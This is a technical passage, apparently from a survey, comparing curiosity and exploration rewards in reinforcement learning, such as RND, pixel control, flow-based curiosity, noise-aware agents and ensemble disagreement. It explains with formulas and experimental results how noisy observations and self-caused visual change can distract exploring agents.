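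If the television shows new static on every press, no image repeats. An exact count n is then always 1, so the bonus stays at 1. Scoring observations instead of transitions removes the reward for reshuffling old images, but an agent can still earn reward by producing new ones.

Even a finite set of channels can be too large for an agent to exhaust. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built mazes in which every piece of wall took one of five random colours at each step. The mazes measured 21 by 21 squares, and just 20 pieces of wall allow about 95 trillion patterns. There was no extrinsic reward, and walking into a wall ended the episode. Agents trained with RND learned to avoid the walls but didn't explore, because going back and forth between two squares produced a new image every time.

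OpenAI had written in its blog post that the design of RND made it "immune to the noisy-TV problem". The claim holds for a television with a few channels. It would also hold for static if the predictor had unlimited training, because each image has a fixed target and the predictor could in principle learn them all. But the agent has to choose its actions long before then. Hou and colleagues warn that noise dominates early exploration when a method takes a long time to learn to filter it out.

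Le and colleagues tested RND with an agent that carried a television through a 3D maze. The agent could watch the television at any time, and each look showed a new image of white noise. It earned 1 point for finding a red box. The researchers compared the RND reward at seven moments, two showing white noise, three showing ordinary walls and two showing the box, and the reward was highest for white noise. After 4 million training steps, agents without an intrinsic reward had an average score of about 0.85, and RND agents scored lower.

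Le and colleagues' own method adds a memory for prediction errors and rewards the agent for unfamiliar kinds of error instead of large ones. This raised RND's score by about 25%, to 0.9, and the agent watched television less often. Static still produced more reward than anything else in the comparison, including the red box.

Bhaskara and Wang isolated the cause by running RND twice in their grid of fixed and random patterns, once giving its networks the pattern that the agent sensed and once giving them the coordinates of the agent's cell. After training, the forward model's error on the fixed patterns was 6.84 when RND used the sensed patterns, nearly as bad as with a prediction-error reward. With coordinates it was 2.22, slightly better than the 2.35 of an agent that moved at random. Coordinates contain no noise, so every cell eventually became familiar.

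Episodic curiosity is a less clear case because its comparison network also learns. Its training data labels two images of static that are one step apart as "close", so the network could learn that static doesn't indicate distance and rely on the rest of the view. That may be why fresh static wasn't consistently worse than 30 photos in the DMLab tests. In the hard maze, the online version scored 12.5 with action-triggered static and 16.8 with 30 photos, while the basic version scored 11.3 with static and 7.4 with photos.

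*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes a newer method that also learns from how observations are spaced in time. Its agent covered all of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a region of television noise. This fits the idea that such training can teach a network to ignore noise, but covering a grid is an easier test than finding a goal while carrying a television.

### Counts and newer distillation rewards

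An exact visit count depends on what the designer treats as the same place. If the designer counts visits to each cell, new patterns can't inflate the reward. But Bhaskara and Wang also tried a reward based on visit counts, which produced an error of 5.59, well above that of random movement. A visit count rewards a cell with nothing to learn as much as a cell with a learnable pattern. This may explain part of the error, but not all of it, because RND with coordinates also ignores learnability and did far better. The count-based results also varied more between runs than those of any other method.

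Counting images is harder, since an agent with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Some methods use a *pseudo-count*, derived from a model of how common an image is. A new image can then have a count above zero if it resembles earlier ones. In principle, such a model could treat all static as one familiar kind of image, but that depends on how it measures resemblance.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compute a similar count within each episode. Their reward is roughly 1/√n, where n is the summed similarity between the current observation's features and the nearest ones in memory. With features from a fixed random network, their agent went back and forth in the coloured maze as the RND agent did. With inverse dynamics features, it explored each branch as far as it could before trying another. The wall colours, like the leaves in the breeze, change whatever the agent does,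 so these features can leave them out.

Predictable changes can also create novelty. *Pitfall!* displays a timer, which makes observations in the same room differ. A forward model could learn to predict the timer, so the timer should add little to a prediction-error reward, but it can keep a novelty reward high. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest the timer as one of three possible reasons why one of their agents scored 15,200 without RND and 9,400 with it. They ran each version only three times, and the scores varied a lot.

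RND is also an imperfect substitute for counting because it can give quite different rewards to observations the agent has met equally often. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, address this by adding randomness to the target. Each time the agent meets an observation, the method draws a new target from a bell curve around a fixed mean. After n visits, the predictor's best output is the average of the n targets it has received. The expected squared distance between that average and the true mean is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the bell curve.

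The reward is the predictor's squared distance from the mean, so it shrinks roughly as 1/n. A reward based on distance from the random target itself would never disappear. If σ is zero, the method becomes ordinary RND. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 8,239, compared with 5,494 for RND in the same tests.

Fang and colleagues' experiments used Atari games, simulated robots and *Mountain Car*, so they don't show what happens with static. The formula suggests that the problem remains, because each image of fresh static is new and the agent earns a first-visit reward every time, unless the predictor has learned to generalise from earlier static.

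## Rewards for pixel change and optical flow

A reward for visual change takes little computation because it needs neither a forward model nor a record of where the agent has been. In many games, a large change on the screen means that something important has happened. But an agent's own movements can change far more of the image than anything it does to an object.

### Pixel control in the UNREAL agent

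The best-known version is *pixel control*, one of three training exercises that Jaderberg and colleagues added to an agent called UNREAL. The agent receives colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers take the central 80 by 80 pixels and lay a grid over them, with 20 cells on each side and 4 by 4 pixels in each cell. The reward for a cell is

r = (1/48) Σ |x′ − x|

where the sum runs over the cell's 16 pixels in three colour channels, x is a value in the previous image and x′ is the same value in the current one.

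Each of the 400 cells has its own auxiliary policy, which learns to change that cell as much as possible. Only a separate base policy, which learns from the extrinsic reward, chooses the agent's actions. The auxiliary policies learn from a recording of the agent's last 2,000 steps by estimating how much each action would change each cell.

This training helps because all the policies share the network's memory and the layers that process images. Estimating which action will change a cell requires those layers to encode information such as where the walls are and how the view shifts when the agent turns. The base policy can then use the same information to find its goal.

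With all three exercises, the agent's average score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a 3D game platform, rose from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. The agent also reached the old agent's best score about ten times faster. In a separate test on three maze levels, learning to control pixel changes worked better than learning to predict them. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) added pixel control to an agent that learned 30 DMLab levels at once. After about 2 billion frames, a fraction of the original training data, this agent matched the final score of the same agent without pixel control.

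If one of UNREAL's auxiliary policies learns that spinning on the spot is the best way to change its cell, the agent still won't spin, because the base policy gets no reward for it. Many of Labyrinth's walls and floors shimmer and pulse, so an agent rewarded for pixel change could collect easy reward by standing still and facing one. In UNREAL, the worst likely outcome is that the shared layers use some of their capacity on shimmering walls. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect a similar problem with another auxiliary task they tried, reconstructing the whole image, which sped up early learning but lowered the final scores.

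### A striped wall, a cup and a light switch

The protection disappears if the policy that acts receives the reward. Suppose the household robot's reward is the average pixel change across its view, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It faces a wall of vertical stripes whose brightness alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. If it turns its camera by exactly one stripe, every pixel changes by 0.6, so the reward is 0.6.

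Now suppose the robot removes a cup that fills 2% of the view, and each pixel behind the cup differs from it by 0.6. Ignoring the arm's movement, the reward is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, a fiftieth of the reward for the camera turn. Sliding the cup elsewhere in the view would change twice as many pixels, but the camera turn would still earn 25 times as much.

The robot can turn the camera back at the next step and earn another 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, swinging the camera back and forth forever gives a total discounted reward of 60, and removing and replacing the cup forever gives 1.2.

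The light switch can earn the robot nearly as much reward as the camera. If the robot turns off the only lamp, half the pixels fall from 0.2 to 0 and the other half from 0.8 to 0, an average change of 0.5. Turning the lamp on again earns the same, and the thousandth flick earns as much as the first. Sitting in the dark earns nothing, so the robot has to keep flicking the switch.

Pixel change is a poor measure of movement, though. If the robot faces alternating stripes and turns by two of them, the new image is identical to the old one and the reward is zero. If it faces a blank wall, it gets almost no reward however much it turns. To get a high reward, an agent would therefore have to find a scene with strong contrast and a suitable turning angle, which it could well do by trial and error.

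All of this follows from the formula, but there seems to be no documented case of an agent spinning its camera to earn a pixel-change reward. *Learning Active Camera for Multi-Object Navigation* (2022) includes a penalty for each camera turn, partly to prevent constant turning. Its main exploration reward, however, is for newly explored area, and the penalty may only be a precaution.

*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world that contains a key and a door. The agent observes a grid of numbers in which 10 marks the agent and 5 marks the key. If an empty cell is 0, one step changes two cells by 10 each, a distance of about 14, while picking up the key changes one cell by 5. The researchers calculated the rewards from randomly collected moves and found that walking around earned more than picking up the key. They concluded that an agent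 trained on this reward would not pick up the key.

Their own reward depends on how rare a change is, not how large:

r = 1/(N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) counts how often the agent has reached the new state and N(c) counts how often it has seen this kind of change. Once the robot has flicked the light a few hundred times, the reward for the next flick is tiny. But Parisi and colleagues also reset the counts at random moments, because otherwise all rewards would shrink to zero during long training without a task. After each reset, the light switch would be worth flicking again, along with everything else.

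### Two agents that acted on visual change

In Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues' (2017) *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a pixel-change reward did reach the policy that acts. The agent has two levels. Every 100 steps, the upper level selects one of 36 patches of the screen, and the lower level, which plays the game, earns

r = 0.05 × (squared change in the patch) / (squared change in the whole image)

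The division removes most of the reward for turning a camera. If the whole image changes evenly, each patch accounts for 1/36 of the change, so the reward is about 0.0014. If a cup moves within the chosen patch while everything else stays still, the reward is the full 0.05. But the size of the change no longer affects the reward, so a single blinking pixel in an otherwise still image would also produce 0.05.

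In screenshots from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the trained agent moved the character to the selected patch and made it jump around there to produce reward. The designers partly wanted this, since it let the upper level send the character to useful places. In another sequence, the lower level ignored the patch and went to collect the key, which earned game score.

Agents that received only the intrinsic reward scored very poorly. In all four games that Dilokthanakul and colleagues compared, the best mixture of intrinsic reward and game score gave the game score three quarters of the weight. They later found that an agent without the upper level, using changes inside the network instead of pixel changes, did equally well in *Montezuma's Revenge* with a similar mixture. They concluded that the benefit came mostly from learning useful features, which UNREAL gets without letting the reward influence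 its actions.

A clearer case of flicker-seeking comes from a robot arm. In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020) wanted the arm to learn to lift a coloured block. They reduced each camera image to two numbers, the average horizontal and vertical positions of all pixels of the block's colour. The arm earned auxiliary rewards for moving these averages left, right, up or down. As in UNREAL, each reward had its own policy, but here the policies took turns controlling the arm.

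The simulated arm learned to lift the block only when it received the auxiliary rewards, and this took about 4,000 episodes on each of 64 parallel copies. A real arm needed about 9,000 episodes, or six days.

The reward for increasing a value z is

r = (z_now − z_before) / (z_max − z_min)

which is negative when z falls. When the researchers rewarded increases without penalising decreases, the agent quickly learned to move the gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block. They observed this in training, although they don't report how much reward it earned.

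Suppose that covering part of the block shifts the average by 5% of its range, uncovering it shifts the average back, and γ is 0.99. If only increases count, repeating this forever yields a discounted return of 0.05/(1 − γ²), or about 2.5. With the penalty, the return falls to about 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 the agent gets for shifting the average once and leaving it there.

Even with the penalty, when too much of the background had the same colour as the block, the agent stopped learning to handle the block and used the arm to hide background pixels instead. The penalty also does not carry over directly to pixel control, which adds up absolute differences. A pixel that gets darker counts as much as one that gets brighter, so there is no opposite change to penalise.

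### Optical flow and the error in estimating it

Methods for estimating optical flow usually assume *brightness constancy*, meaning that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. If F(p) is the arrow that shows how far pixel p has shifted, the assumption is

x(p) = x′(p + F(p))

where x and x′ are the current and next images. The estimated arrows are the ones that come closest to making this true across the image.

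The simplest flow reward would be the average length of the arrows, which has the same weakness as pixel change. Turning the camera by 10 pixels gives every pixel an arrow of length 10, while sliding the cup by 10 pixels gives an average of 0.02 × 10, or 0.2, so turning the camera again earns fifty times the reward. Designers can also use flow without rewarding it. *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects* (2019) gave it to simulated walking and swimming robots as an extra input, which improved their control. An agent in that setup gains nothing by producing motion for its own sake.

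The flow-based curiosity module (FICM) by Yang and colleagues rewards the error in estimating flow instead of the amount. The error compares both images with the versions that the network rebuilds by moving pixels along its arrows:

L = ‖x′ − x̂′‖² + ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂′ and x̂ are the rebuilt images. The agent's reward is L multiplied by a constant, and the network trains to make L smaller.

A forward model can't predict which way a ball will go if it bounces left or right at random, but FICM's flow network is given the image after the bounce and only has to match it with the earlier one. The network should also be able to learn the effect of turning the camera, because the whole image shifts together. Only the strip that comes into view at the edge has no match in the earlier image.

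Yang and colleagues first trained agents on the intrinsic reward alone in *Super Mario Bros.* and five Atari games full of moving objects. FICM agents scored higher than agents with ICM, random features or RND in every game except *Seaquest*, where the results were similar. In the *Doom* maze, FICM agents learned to reach the goal faster than the others and kept reaching it, while RND agents never learned to. Results were mixed on six Atari games that are hard to explore. FICM did best in *Gravitar* and learned *Venture* fastest, but RND was ahead in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Most of these results are averages of three runs.

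An earlier version of the work, *Never Forget* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2019), describes another advantage of FICM in the *Doom* maze. After about 10 million steps, the ICM agent's performance fell sharply and its intrinsic reward suddenly rose, while the FICM agent's performance did not drop. The researchers infer that ICM's forward model had forgotten places it had learned earlier and treated them as new.

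FICM works badly when things irrelevant to the task move. In *BeamRider*, a space shooter, the moving background produced large errors and drew the agent's attention away from the enemies. Yang and colleagues saw this distraction in maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent. However, when the agent also received the game score, it did no worse than an agent trained on the score alone. FICM also works badly when the important objects barely move, because the reward is then close to zero.

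### Flicker without motion

A flickering lamp changes brightness while nothing moves, which breaks the assumption of brightness constancy. Under a reward for the amount of flow, the lamp should earn nothing, because the true arrows all have length zero. But a real estimator can mistake flicker for motion. Suppose the stripes are on a screen, and the dark and light ones swap places. The robot would get the same two images by turning its camera one stripe, so an estimator that has only the images can't distinguish the two cases.

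FICM has a different problem with the lamp. When the lamp goes off, the flow network has to rebuild a black image from stripes of 0.2 and 0.8. Moving pixels can't produce anything darker than 0.2, so the squared error is at least 0.04 per pixel. The network also has to rebuild the stripes from the black image, which gives squared errors of 0.04 and 0.64, or 0.34 on average. The total is at least 0.38 per pixel, and it is the same when the lamp comes back on.

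Training can't reduce this error, so the lamp would be a lasting source of reward, like the television in the maze, even though the lamp isn't random. Unlike a forward model, FICM's network doesn't receive the action, but receiving it wouldn't help, because no set of flow vectors can turn a light wall into a dark one. This is an inference from the loss, since Yang and colleagues did not test a light switch.

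A reward for pixel change therefore rewards both repeated flicker and repeated camera turns indefinitely. A reward for the amount of flow also rewards the camera turns indefinitely, but it rewards the flicker only if the flow estimator wrongly registers it as motion. FICM should gradually stop rewarding the camera turns but continue to reward the flicker.

### Large arm movements

Prediction error can also favour large movements when the camera stays still. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms in front of a fixed camera, using a method called DySCOVER. The arms' only purpose was to collect images for training a network to compress and reconstruct what the camera recorded. The basic reward was the network's error in reconstructing each new image. DySCOVER adds a second reward based on a forward model's error in predicting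 the compressed image.

The researchers noticed that using this prediction error directly encouraged large, jerky arm movements. A large action changes the compressed image a lot, which leaves more room for error even when the agent has little to learn from it. They therefore trained another small network to estimate the error that the forward model normally makes in a given situation, and used the reward

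r = max(0, log e − log b)

where e is the actual error and b is the expected one. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) If a sweeping movement normally produces an error of 4 and does so again, it earns nothing. If a small movement normally produces 0.1 and now produces 0.2, it earns ln 2, or about 0.69. Such learned baselines belong to a wider family of rewards for improvement in prediction.

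After 10 million steps, the researchers tested the image network on 3,000 new images of the arm in random positions:

| Reward | Error in rebuilding images (× 10⁻⁴) | Reduction compared with image error alone |
|---|---|---|
| None, random actions | 4.08 | −25.9% |
| Image error | 3.24 | – |
| Prediction error | 3.12 | 3.7% |
| Image error and raw prediction error | 3.02 | 6.8% |
| Image error and prediction error above baseline | 2.77 | 14.5% |

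Large movements showed the network more varied arm positions, so the raw prediction error still improved on image error alone. But subtracting the baseline roughly doubled the improvement. Over three repeated runs, the standard deviation of DySCOVER's result was about 4% of its mean, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence for jerky movement is weaker, because Zarifis and colleagues judged it from example runs, which show one part of the action at a time, and did not measure how far or how fast the arms moved overall.

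### Subtracting the agent's own motion

A more direct remedy is to remove the agent's own movement from the image before computing the reward. Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) did this in *ALAN* with a real robot arm in two toy kitchens. They trained a network on 200 images to recognise the arm and mask it out, then blurred the images to remove shadows and reflections, and marked the pixels that had changed. The robot received reward for these changes, and also for changes its models were uncertain about. After exploring each kitchen for fewer than 150 attempts of 20 steps, it could open a cabinet or pick up a knife when given a picture of the result.

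Mendonca and colleagues got better exploration when they compared each image with the first one of the attempt instead of the previous one. They suggest that changes between successive images were too small to detect reliably. With this comparison, a robot that opens a cabinet and leaves it open earns reward at every remaining step, because the image still differs from the first one. It would earn less by repeatedly opening and closing the door. A light switch might still be a problem, because one flick could make most of the image differ from the first one for the rest of the attempt, but the researchers did not test this.

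Masking the arm is enough when the camera is fixed. When the camera moves with the agent, Parisi and colleagues compute the reward from a view in all directions, so turning on the spot doesn't change it. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) tried this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where turning replaces almost the entire observation. With panoramic views, its curiosity method succeeded in two environments where it had previously failed. RND also improved, but still did poorly in the harder environments. The panorama was used only to compute the reward, and the policy kept its ordinary view. A real robot would need extra cameras or have to make a full turn after every move.

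Another option is to calculate the optical flow that the camera's movement should produce and subtract it from the measured flow. For a pure rotation, the expected flow depends only on the turn. If the camera moves forwards or sideways, nearby objects shift further than distant ones, so the calculation also needs the distance to each object.

Suppose the camera turns by 10 pixels while the cup moves another 3 pixels in the same direction. After the camera's motion is subtracted, the wall has arrows of length 0 and the cup has arrows of length 3. The cup fills 2% of the image, so the average is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. A 1% error in the estimated turn would leave an arrow of length 0.1 at every pixel of the wall, which would add about 0.1 to the average, more than the cup does. The robot could then get more reward by turning its camera in ways that are hard to estimate than by moving the cup.

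An agent can also learn how its own body changes the image. Zarifis and colleagues first trained their arm in an empty scene, where all visual change came from the arm itself, and added objects afterwards. They expected the forward model to predict the arm well by then, so that objects would cause most of the remaining error. The arm trained with DySCOVER moved objects more than 5 centimetres about 18% more often than an arm rewarded only for image error. In an example run, DySCOVER's prediction reward tended to rise while an object was moving.

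Even with these corrections for body or camera movement, the agent is still rewarded for flicking a light switch, unless a forward model has learned what the switch does. Subtracting all the change the agent causes would also remove the reward for moving the cup, which the designer wants to keep.

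## Separating noise from ignorance: noise estimates and ensembles

A television stays rewarding under prediction error because part of the error never shrinks, and correcting for the agent's own movement doesn't change that. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard way to split a model's expected squared error:

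error = noise + bias + variance

The noise is the randomness of the outcome itself. The bias is systematic error, which can arise, for instance, when the model is too simple. The variance measures how much the prediction would change if the model had trained on a different sample of experience. It is high where there is little data and falls as more is collected.

An agent has the most to learn where its model's variance is high, but it observes only the total error, which also includes noise. A designer can estimate the noise and subtract it from the error, or train several models and measure how much their predictions differ.

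### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues call their agents aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs). An AMA's forward model predicts each number in the next observation and also the variance of that number around the prediction. The reward is

r = ‖x′ − μ‖² − η·v

where x′ is the next observation, μ is the prediction, v is the sum of the predicted variances and η sets how much of v to subtract. (Some later papers write this weight as λ, but the original uses λ for a different setting, explained below.)

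Suppose each observation is a single number. A television shows 0 or 10 at random, so the best prediction is 5 and the squared error is always 25. In a new room the observation is always 8, but the model at first predicts 3, so the squared error is also 25. The model has already learned the television's variance and expects a variance of 4 in the room. With η at 1, the rewards are:

| Place | Squared error | Predicted variance | Reward |
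|---|---|---|---|
| Television, after many visits | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| New room, first visit | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| New room, after many visits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike plain prediction error, the AMA reward favours the room, but only once the model has seen enough television to learn its variance.

Nobody tells the model the true variance. For a single number with squared error e², it trains to minimise

L = e²/v + λ·log v

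A high v shrinks the first term, which lowers the loss where the model predicts badly. The second term discourages a high v everywhere else. If e² stays the same on average, the loss is lowest at v = e²/λ. The best variance estimate equals the average squared error when λ is 1, and a tenth of it when λ is 10.

A weakness of this formula is that v follows the squared error whatever its cause. If the motion of a bunch of keys is too complicated for the network, the model will assign it a high variance and the reward will disappear, although a better model could learn it. Even in a room the network can learn, the reward can disappear early if the variance estimate adjusts faster than the prediction improves.

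### A noise button in mazes and games

A fuller version of the paper, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, describes tests in MiniGrid mazes with four or six rooms. One of the agent's seven actions, "done", filled about half of the next observation with random numbers and had no other effect. The researchers counted how many different states each agent visited, over five runs.

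AMAs explored about as well as agents rewarded for plain prediction error when there was no noise. Adding noise made the prediction-error agents visit far fewer states but left the AMAs almost unaffected. Agents with RND also explored poorly with noise, while agents rewarded for disagreement between several models coped well with it.

Disagreement gave different results in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*. The agents received no game score, and an extra action replaced the next frame with a random greyscale photo. AMAs did much better than agents rewarded for plain pixel error, while the noise trapped agents that used RND, ICM or model disagreement. Without the extra action, however, RND and ICM outperformed AMAs, which predicted raw pixels.

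In *Mario*, the researchers also tried random pixels instead of photos. Only the AMAs avoided a collapse, and model disagreement did considerably worse than with photos. The AMAs' scores slipped slightly late in training, which the researchers attribute to a lack of new things to find, since other curiosity methods also declined with longer training.

They also found randomness already present in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where the player drives through a maze robbing banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves through the side of the screen. An ICM agent without a score learned to leave and re-enter the screen repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. When the researchers added a variance estimate to the same features, the agent no longer did this.

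An AMA that predicted pixels found another way to play, by robbing no banks. The police then didn't chase it, so it could explore for very long episodes. Two of its five runs explored extremely well, two did well, and one stopped exploring.

### When the variance estimate is wrong

If the AMA in the earlier example estimates the television's variance at 15 instead of 25, it will earn 10 at every step. If it overestimates the new room's variance at 40, it earns −15 on the first visit and may leave before learning anything. The researchers acknowledge that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where exploration depends on them most.

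The two settings can cause the same errors. If v reaches its best value of e²/λ, the reward for noise is

r = e² × (1 − η/λ)

This is positive when η is smaller than λ, so some noise is still rewarded. The table compares that calculation with the paper's tests of different settings. The *Mario* results show the farthest distance reached, and the MiniGrid results show the number of new states.

| Environment | η | λ | Predicted reward for noise | Result without noise | Result with noise |
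|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mario* | 2 | 0.1 | Negative | 598 | 641 |
| *Mario* | 2 | 1 | Negative | 616 | 715 |
| *Mario* | 1 | 1 | Zero | 725 | 814 |
| *Mario* | 0.5 | 1 | Positive | 568 | 516 |
| *Mario* | 2 | 10 | Positive | 1,092 | 451 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | Negative | 115 | 107 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | Negative | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | Negative | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | Zero | 85 | 5 |
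| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | Positive | 44 | 3 |

In *Mario*, the noise reduced the distance only under the two settings for which the formula predicts a positive reward. The setting where distance fell most also gave by far the best result without noise, perhaps because it leaves most of the prediction error in the reward. A designer who doesn't know whether the environment contains a television would find it hard to choose a setting.

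The MiniGrid results fit less well, because exploration collapsed at η = 1 and λ = 1, where noise should produce no reward on average. The researchers suggest that observations made up mostly of empty cells make the network less likely to predict variance. Another possible cause is that they set all negative rewards to zero in MiniGrid. If the variance estimate is 25 and the squared error alternates between 10 and 40, the rewards are −15 and 15, which average zero. With the negative rewards set to zero, the average is 7.5.

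Subtracting too much also causes problems. With η at 2 and a correct variance estimate, the reward for watching the television would be −25 per step. A robot would then lose reward for crossing a living room with the television on, even if there were an unexplored room on the other side.

### Disagreement between several models

An agent doesn't need to know how noisy the television is if it can measure the variance part of the error directly. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak and colleagues trained five forward models and used the reward

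r = (1/k) Σ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where k is the number of models, fᵢ(x, a) is one model's prediction and f̄(x, a) is the average of all the predictions. The next observation doesn't appear in the formula. A strange image can't increase the reward when it arrives, and affects later rewards only through the models' training.

Disagreement falls both in learnable places and at a television:

1. The models start with different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience.
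2. In a new room they have no relevant data, so their predictions differ and the reward is high.
3. As the agent gathers data there, every model gets closer to the right answer, and their predictions converge.
4. At the television there is no right answer to learn. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average of the images in its sample.
5. As the samples grow, their averages become more alike. The disagreement shrinks even though every model is still wrong at each step.

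For the television that shows 0 or 10, the average of n images has a variance of 25/n, so if the models fit their samples perfectly, their disagreement is about 2.5 after 10 images, 0.25 after 100 and 0.025 after 1,000. The prediction error stays at 25.

Comparing the models' errors instead of their predictions doesn't work as well. If the right answer is 8 and two models predict 3 and 13, both have a squared error of 25, although their predictions are 10 apart. When Pathak and colleagues tested both rewards in Atari games, the variance of the errors did much worse than the variance of the predictions.

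In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, disagreement fell almost to zero for both the predictable and the random pairs. In a rebuilt version of the maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error without the television, and better with it. It also outperformed earlier methods in Atari games that repeated the previous action half the time.

On a real robot arm, after 700 interactions, the policy trained on disagreement touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions. Random actions did so 17% of the time, and a policy trained on prediction error only 1%. But the two trained policies also differed in how they learned. Disagreement doesn't depend on the next observation, so the first policy could be trained by calculating directly how a change in the action would change the reward. The prediction-error policy had to learn this by trial and error.

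### Information gain and planning ahead

Disagreement is closely related to expected information gain, which is the total uncertainty about an outcome minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. Suppose several models predict a coin toss. If all of them give heads a 50% chance, the total uncertainty and each model's own uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the toss provides no information. If half are certain of heads and half are certain of tails, the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own uncertainty is zero. The toss then provides 1 bit of information because it shows which models are right.

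In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) derive disagreement as an approximation to this quantity. They give every model the same fixed variance, so the uncertainty within each model is constant and can be left out of the reward.

Plan2Explore learns a world model, which can simulate what would happen after a series of actions. Five small networks predict the features of the next image at each simulated step, and the policy trains with their disagreement as its reward. The agent can therefore head for places it expects to learn from, even if it has never visited them. An agent without planning learns that a place is rewarding only after visiting it, by which time the place is less new. A version of Plan2Explore that planned only one step ahead did worse.

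Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or run, using only camera images. It explored without any task reward and then learned each task inside its world model. It almost matched an agent that had received the task reward all along. But these tasks had no noisy television, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to noise. For that, the researchers rely on the argument that disagreement will eventually reach zero "given enough samples".

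Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result. Under certain assumptions, including that the noise has the same variance everywhere, a reward for information gain shrinks to zero as data accumulate. For one class of models, they show that it shrinks at the rate

n^(−1/(2 + D/α))

where n is the number of observations, D is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the environment's dynamics are. If D/α is 2, halving the reward takes 16 times as much data. If D/α is 8, it takes 1,024 times as much. The rate assumes that the data come from random sampling, and an agent that chooses its data well may do better.

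Caron and colleagues also give an example in which the noise varies from place to place. Total predicted uncertainty was highest in the noisiest region, even though the models had plenty of data there, while expected information gain stayed low. The designer should therefore not reward total uncertainty.

### Conditional Information Gain

Plan2Explore rewards each step of a simulated path separately. A path that lingers at one uncertain junction can therefore collect reward for the same gap in the model many times. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this with a reward called Conditional Information Gain:

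rₜ = log(Kₜₜ + σ²d − qₜ)

Here Kₜₜ is the disagreement at step t, which is the Plan2Explore reward up to a constant factor. The noise floor, σ²d, is the estimated noise per feature multiplied by the number of features. The last term, qₜ, is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps on the same path explain.

To calculate qₜ, the method compares how the models differ at each pair of steps. If the same model deviates from the average in the same way at both steps, visiting both would largely resolve the same uncertainty. For the second step on a path,

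q₂ = K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + σ²d)

where K₁₂ measures the overlap between the two steps.

Suppose the disagreement is 8 at both steps and the noise floor is 2. If the overlap is complete, K₁₂ is also 8, so q₂ is 6.4 and the reward is ln 3.6, or 1.28. If there is no overlap, the reward is ln 10, or 2.30. If the models fully agree about a television, the reward for watching it is ln 2, or 0.69. The reward is the same wherever disagreement is zero, so the television has no advantage over a familiar room.

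Unlike an AMA's variance estimate, the noise floor is a single number for the whole environment, and the formula adds it instead of subtracting it. Adding it reduces the effect of tiny disagreements on the reward. With a floor of 2, an increase in disagreement from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the reward by about 0.04. Without a floor, the logarithm would rise by 2.3.

Joseph and colleagues estimate the noise from the squared error of the models' average prediction. This overestimates the noise somewhat, because the average is also wrong about things the models haven't learned yet.

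### Twelve tasks, six of them in MiniGrid

The experiments compared CIG with six other methods on twelve tasks, with five runs per method and task. The agents never received a task reward. All used the same type of world model and planned 15 steps ahead, so they differed mainly in their intrinsic reward.

Six tasks were in MiniGrid, where the measure was how often an agent happened to reach the goal. Three of these had no added noise, and in the other three the otherwise useless "drop" action gave the floor or a small ball new random colours. The remaining six tasks used simulated robots, and the measure was how many different places or arrangements of objects the agents reached. Two of the robot tasks also had noise triggered by the agent's actions.

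In all three noisy MiniGrid tasks, the methods without an ensemble (a group of models) almost stopped succeeding. These were ICM, RND, E3B (a novelty bonus that resets each episode) and APT (which rewards states far from others in the same batch). Plan2Explore and CIG kept succeeding, CIG more often.

An ensemble alone was not enough. The sixth competing method, which multiplied Plan2Explore's ensemble disagreement by the E3B bonus, also fell to almost zero. However, it had done worse than Plan2Explore in two of the noise-free mazes, so the noise may not be the only cause.

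The robot tasks were less clear-cut:

- In a maze for a four-legged robot, one of the agent's controls could change the wall colours at random. CIG kept nearly all of its coverage, while Plan2Explore lost some. The methods without an ensemble got little farther than where they started.
- In a puzzle with nine buttons, pressing the middle one changed the robot arm's colours. RND kept most of its coverage without using an ensemble. The combination of E3B and Plan2Explore did best, and even improved on its result without noise, which the researchers can't explain.

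CIG's biggest failure came in a noise-free MiniGrid task, where the agent had to move a ball, find a hidden key and unlock a door. APT succeeded about twice as often. Joseph and colleagues suggest that spreading out evenly works well when a task requires reaching many scattered objects. When they added noise to the same task, APT almost never succeeded.

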